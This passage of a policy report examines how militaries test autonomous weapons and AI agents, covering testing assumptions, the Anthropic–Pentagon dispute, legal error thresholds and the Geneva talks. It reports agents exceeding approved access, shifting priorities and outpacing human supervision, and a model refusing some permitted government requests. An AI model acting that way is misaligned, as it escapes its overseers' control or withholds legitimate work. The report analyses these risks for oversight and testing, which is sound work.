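The British method can adapt more easily to a learned component, because a contractor can argue from error rates, area limits and monitors without fitting them into categories written for conventional code. It also depends more on the quality of the argument, and having a safety case did not prevent a Nimrod aircraft from catching fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

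### AI agents and the assumptions behind military tests

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods can fulfil such promises. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted the 240 testing practices mentioned earlier, then identified the assumptions about the tested system that each practice depends on. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists.

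They found eight assumptions, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can set bounds on what the system might do | It invents new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| They can specify its inputs | It decides which sources to search |
| Its connections are fixed | It gains access to new tools and databases after approval |
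| Its behaviour is repeatable | Small variations build up from step to step |
| Test results stay valid | It stores memories that change its later behaviour |
| Its objective stays the same | It changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| Results for the parts apply to the whole | Several agents pass work to one another and produce new behaviour |
| A person can supervise it | It works too fast, or too obscurely, for the operator to follow |

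If an agent takes 20 steps to produce a plan, and at each step has a 2% chance of making a different choice from last time, about a third of repeated runs will differ somewhere. If one agent plans an air strike, another plans supply flights, and both assign the same aircraft, each plan could pass its own test even though a commander cannot carry out both.

The researchers conclude that testers cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They think four narrower kinds of claim are possible, if the methods for testing them mature:

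- The agent works within a stated set of missions and conditions.
- It reached its answer by acceptable steps, as well as giving an acceptable answer.
- Separate software enforces certain limits while it runs.
- Its results vary between runs by a known amount.

For example, testers could give an agent the same planning problem 300 times, clearing its memory before each run. If it never assigned a unit that was out of fuel, the 3/n rule would support a claim that it makes this mistake in less than 1% of runs on that problem. The claim would no longer apply once the agent gained a new data source or began to keep its memory between runs. Separate software that rejects any plan using a unit that is out of fuel would give a stronger guarantee, provided the fuel records were correct.

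Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and tests work, without running agents through the tests. They used public documents, so secret programs may already have better methods. The experiments described earlier support the view that two of the assumptions fail, since agents varied between runs and responded differently to reworded instructions. There is less direct evidence that the other assumptions fail in a military setting.

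The study excludes older kinds of machine learning, so its findings don't apply to a simple missile seeker, which has no memory and cannot choose its own data. They would apply to the kind of command software that CSIS wants the directive to cover. If the directive covered that software, it would therefore require testing that nobody yet knows how to do in full.

### What auditors found in practice

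Some of the evidence that Richard and colleagues ask for can come only from systems in use, so their narrower claims depend on monitoring after deployment. Engineers have to build logging into a system before anyone can monitor it. Adding it later costs more, and failures that happen in the meantime go unrecorded.

In December 2025, GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on weapons testing in general. It found that the department's policies did not fully reflect leading companies' methods, such as testing a design repeatedly as it develops, using digital models, and getting early feedback from users. This supports Ding's argument that the military often discovers faults when they are already expensive to fix.

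The department also has fewer people to oversee tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for the operational testing of autonomous weapons and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the functions he was removing redundant, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

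The armed services carry out most of the tests, and the office mainly reviews their plans and results, so the cut does not prove that tests have become worse. But Congress wanted an independent office because the services want the weapons they are testing, and that office now has half as many people to examine a growing number of autonomous systems.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons much faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type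 needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that without legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The milestones in Vincent's article cover guidance to the services, career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

Funding has grown even faster than the organisation. A group set up in late 2025 to develop autonomous warfare started with $225 million. According to CSIS, the request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, or about 240 times as much.

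The department's reason is that delay also leads to deaths. It states this most clearly about counter-drone weapons. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson contrasts a fast-moving threat with a slow-moving bureaucracy. A memo of 5 November then required officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memo keeps legal reviews, though they now pass through the task force's legal adviser. It does not apply to autonomous weapons in general, and many counter-drone weapons are not autonomous.

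The argument is valid but limited. Suppose drones kill one person at a base every 20 months on average, and a new weapon would prevent these deaths. Delaying it three months for more testing would result in an expected 0.15 deaths. If the testing found a fault, and fixing it cut the chance of the weapon shooting down a helicopter with ten people on board from 3% to 1%, that would save an expected 0.2 lives, so the delay would be worthwhile. If the same testing took six months, the expected deaths from the delay would rise to 0.3, and the base would do better to use the weapon immediately, perhaps in a restricted area while tests continue.

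An official needs estimates of both risks to make this comparison. MIL-STD-882E already requires a record of the risk of using a weapon, and the memo reasonably adds a record of the risk of withholding it. But the incentives favor approval. An official who refuses a request must report the refusal to a task force that exists to speed up counter-drone work, and a weapon that has had little testing has few known faults to justify a refusal.

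CSIS makes a similar case for autonomous weapons in general, arguing that indefinite caution is not neutral because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from each engagement. But the same paper reports that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest. It also recommends a more careful approach than its warning suggests, in which American forces start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, analyse each mission afterwards, and give the systems more freedom as they learn where the systems fail.

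## Legal and expert judgements: how reliable is reliable enough

Suppose that in tests a drone wrongly targets one civilian vehicle in every 200 it passes. The tests cannot establish whether that error rate is acceptable. Someone has to decide how many wrong attacks to accept for a given military advantage, and whether to compare the drone with a human pilot, an artillery barrage or no attack at all. Lawyers, officials, companies and diplomats have argued about how to make these decisions and who should make them, but they have not agreed on a maximum error rate.

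### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but accepts its basic rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on limiting civilian harm as binding custom. Four of the treaty's rules bear directly on reliability:

- **Indiscriminate weapons:** armed forces may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
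- **Doubt:** if an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar rule protects places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools.
- **Precautions:** people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- **Weapons review:** a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

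None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. The treaty also does not specify what tests a weapons review must include, and it does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders seldom learn how much error a government has accepted.

Judges have faced similar questions about ordinary weapons. In 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2007 that rockets fired from that distance could land about a kilometre off target, and treated them as indiscriminate in that attack. Its finding depended on the rocket, the range and the crowded city. A recognition system could likewise be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a town.

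In a 2011 judgment on the shelling of Croatian towns, trial judges at the same tribunal treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre limit in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they derived it from the evidence. Anyone who proposed a maximum error rate for target recognition would also have to explain how they derived it from the evidence.

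The law professor Charles Trumbull explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law does not require certainty. Civilians can enter a target area while a long-range missile is in flight, for example, so the law judges commanders on whether they made a reasonable assessment in good faith, using what they knew or should have known. Trumbull adds that these duties apply to people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. A commander's information about an autonomous weapon includes its test results, so a commander who ignored a known weakness would have a poor defence.

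### From doubt to a threshold

Lawyers have described the permitted amount of doubt in several ways. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked in 2003 whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule covers only "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. American forces commonly require "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, while a 2013 White House policy on strikes outside war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would die. One officer could take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%.

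Decision theory offers a way to calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, H the harm of wrongly attacking it and L the harm of wrongly holding fire. The expected harm is (1 − p)H if the weapon fires and pL if it does not, so firing does less harm when

p > H / (H + L).

If a wrong attack counts as 19 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should fire only when p is above 95%. The threshold depends on this ratio, which a person still has to choose.

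It can also give an answer that few lawyers would accept. Suppose a ship with a crew of 300 detects an object that is either a missile, which would kill them all, or an airliner carrying 150 people. The threshold is 150/(150 + 300), or 33%, so the ship could fire at something that is probably an airliner. A fixed minimum for p would prevent this, but the British declaration is an argument against one, because it allows danger to the troops to count. L is often much smaller for a drone with nobody on board, which is a good reason for a stricter threshold.

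The value of p also depends on how many harmless objects are nearby, as in the earlier drone example. Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also misidentifies 10% of school buses as armoured vehicles. If it makes no other mistakes and passes 5 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, about half of its selections will be school buses.

Trumbull suggests using this drone at night, when the buses are empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller warhead where civilians may be near a real target. These precautions are sensible, though an empty bus is still a civilian object. They are possible only because the testers discovered that the drone mistakes buses for targets. If it also mistook a type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle and nobody had tested it on ambulances, a commander would not know to keep it away from hospitals.

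A weapon that searches for a long time adds another uncertainty. Trumbull's example is a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might correctly identify a tank and attack it in an open field or on a busy street. Recognition tests do not show how many civilians will be nearby, so the commander has to limit the search time and area enough to make a reasonable estimate of that number.

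### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This question reached court in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

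Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work together on reliability. He also argued that without proper oversight these weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops.

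The best argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer knows its model's failures better than a buyer does. Amodei had told the Pentagon in January that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave". The experiments described earlier partly support this concern, since AI agents gave different results on repeated runs and even the best models misread images. Anthropic's position also went against its financial interest, unlike a drone maker's claim of a high hit rate, though a reputation for caution has commercial value too.

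But in his statement, Amodei does not give an error rate for Claude or specify what rate would be low enough. He also covers only frontier models, not the small recognition networks in a missile seeker. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be in an autonomous weapon, so there was no public combat record to support or contradict him.

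The Pentagon's first answer was that suppliers have no authority over military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On this view, the law and the department's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, already limit what commanders may do, and elected governments should decide how much risk to accept beyond that.

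The second answer, about speed, came in a January memo on AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model follows people's intentions. The department also called for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". This choice about acceptable error applies to AI in general, but the balance between delay and error could be very different for a program that selects targets than for one that drafts supply orders.

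A third answer concerned the opposite failure. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions through the software or see how the Pentagon used Claude, which makes deliberate interference by Anthropic unlikely. But a model can still refuse a task because of its training. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a federal health agency in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangements. Testers could measure this risk by giving the military version several thousand realistic tasks and counting the refusals.

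Both sides could be right about their main point, because Claude may be too unreliable to select targets and a supplier may still be the wrong party to decide this for a government. It is harder to say what a government may do when a supplier refuses. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a security risk to the department's supply chain under two laws.

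The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August 2026 the district judge, Rita Lin, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. Neither court decision establishes whether a frontier model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, because the judges were ruling on the designations.

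### Comparing machines with people

Amodei compared AI with trained, professional troops, but soldiers also make terrible mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that an autonomous weapon need only follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't get tired, angry or frightened. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait for more information where a soldier might shoot first.

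There is plenty of evidence that people misidentify targets and mistreat civilians:

- In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle.
- In a 2006 U.S. Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.
- In a Norwegian experiment published in 2001, officer cadets who had barely slept for days received an order to shoot at what they thought were dummies. The targets were living people, and more than half of the cadets pulled the trigger. The researchers had secretly disabled the rifles.
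- In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken his water containers for explosives.

These cases show that human judgement is a low standard in some conditions, but they do not give an error rate to compare a machine's against. The Gulf War figure is a share of deaths, and it is high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. Nobody counted how often soldiers correctly held fire. The Kabul analysts, who were not exhausted troops under fire, misinterpreted ordinary behaviour on video, and a recognition system could make the same mistake.

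Opponents of Arkin's view reply that machines can do more damage than soldiers even with a lower error rate, because they repeat a mistake quickly and in many places. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of their encounters with civilians and drones in 1%. The soldiers have 100 encounters in a week, wrongly attack twice, and then get new orders that prevent further wrong attacks. A swarm of drones has 1,000 encounters in a day and wrongly attacks ten times before its commanders can review the results and respond.

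Machine errors are also harder to foresee than human ones. An officer knows that soldiers who have not slept for three days will make mistakes, and can rest them, but may not know that a neural network classifies a certain pattern of shadows as a gun. Similarly, Cummings found in her work on self-driving cars that some important causes of crashes became apparent only on the road.

One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct every copy, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. This helps only if someone notices the fault and the repair works. The drones in the example would need a limit on attacks per day, or a person who checks the first few strikes before allowing more.

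To compare an autonomous weapon fairly with soldiers, researchers could show the same several thousand recorded encounters to the weapon's software and to soldiers under realistic time pressure, then count wrong attacks and missed targets for each. They should also test soldiers who have the software's advice, because a military that does not buy the autonomous weapon would probably use that combination. Recordings would still leave out some things soldiers can do, such as calling out to a stranger or waiting to see whether someone surrenders.

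Doing better than unaided soldiers is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it does not satisfy the law by itself, because the duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible. If an operator has time for a brief check that would halve the number of wrong attacks, a commander who skips it has not done everything feasible, even if the weapon already makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

### The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons

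In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning those that target people and limiting the rest, for example by restricting their targets and how long and over what area they operate.

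The argument starts from the duties of the people who plan an attack. They have to judge beforehand whether the attack will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the civilian harm will be excessive. They cannot make these judgements if they cannot foresee what will trigger the weapon, however low its average error rate. The ICRC is especially concerned about learned components, whose behaviour is hard to explain, and about weapons that keep learning after activation, which may no longer behave as they did in tests.

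The predictability of a weapon's mistakes can matter more than its average error rate. For example, one hypothetical weapon might make mistakes in 5% of cases, always in fog, while another makes them in 1% of cases that nobody can predict. A commander can avoid nearly all of the first weapon's mistakes by not using it in fog, but has no similar way to avoid the second's.

The main difficulty is deciding what "sufficiently" means. Gunners can't predict exactly where a shell will land, but artillery is lawful because they know how widely shells scatter and can aim far enough from civilians. The ban makes most sense if it requires similar knowledge about autonomous weapons, namely what kinds of mistakes they make, how often, and in what conditions. The weapon with unexplained mistakes might still be acceptable at sea, far from any civilian ship, but it would be much harder to justify in a city.

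Predictability is also no substitute for accuracy. A weapon that attacks every moving vehicle is perfectly predictable, but using it on a public road would be unlawful. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, time and area address this problem, and engineers can enforce some of them with simple, verifiable software. Critics could object that a ban might exclude a weapon that would have saved civilians by making fewer mistakes than the alternative. The ban's supporters would then have to show that the unexplained mistakes stay rare when conditions change, or accept that the ban will sometimes lead to more deaths.

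### The draft text and the Geneva conference

Governments discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts has spent years on a draft text. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operations. Versions of the draft from 2024 and 2025 treated predictability and reliability as qualities that states should ensure, but set no minimum for either, so a government could accept all of these terms and still approve almost any error rate.

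The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) had described its task as considering what could form the basis of a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

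Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one country can block them. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

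The final decision gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding until it has been drafted. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

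The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters for reliability because a ban on unpredictable weapons would have been one of the prohibitions. The experts can still propose such a ban, but Russia or the United States can block it. Both might more readily accept an international version of the rule suggested earlier for Directive 3000.09, which would require each state to set its own error limit for every autonomous weapon and test the weapon against it. At present, a government can approve a weapon without writing down how many wrong attacks it would accept.
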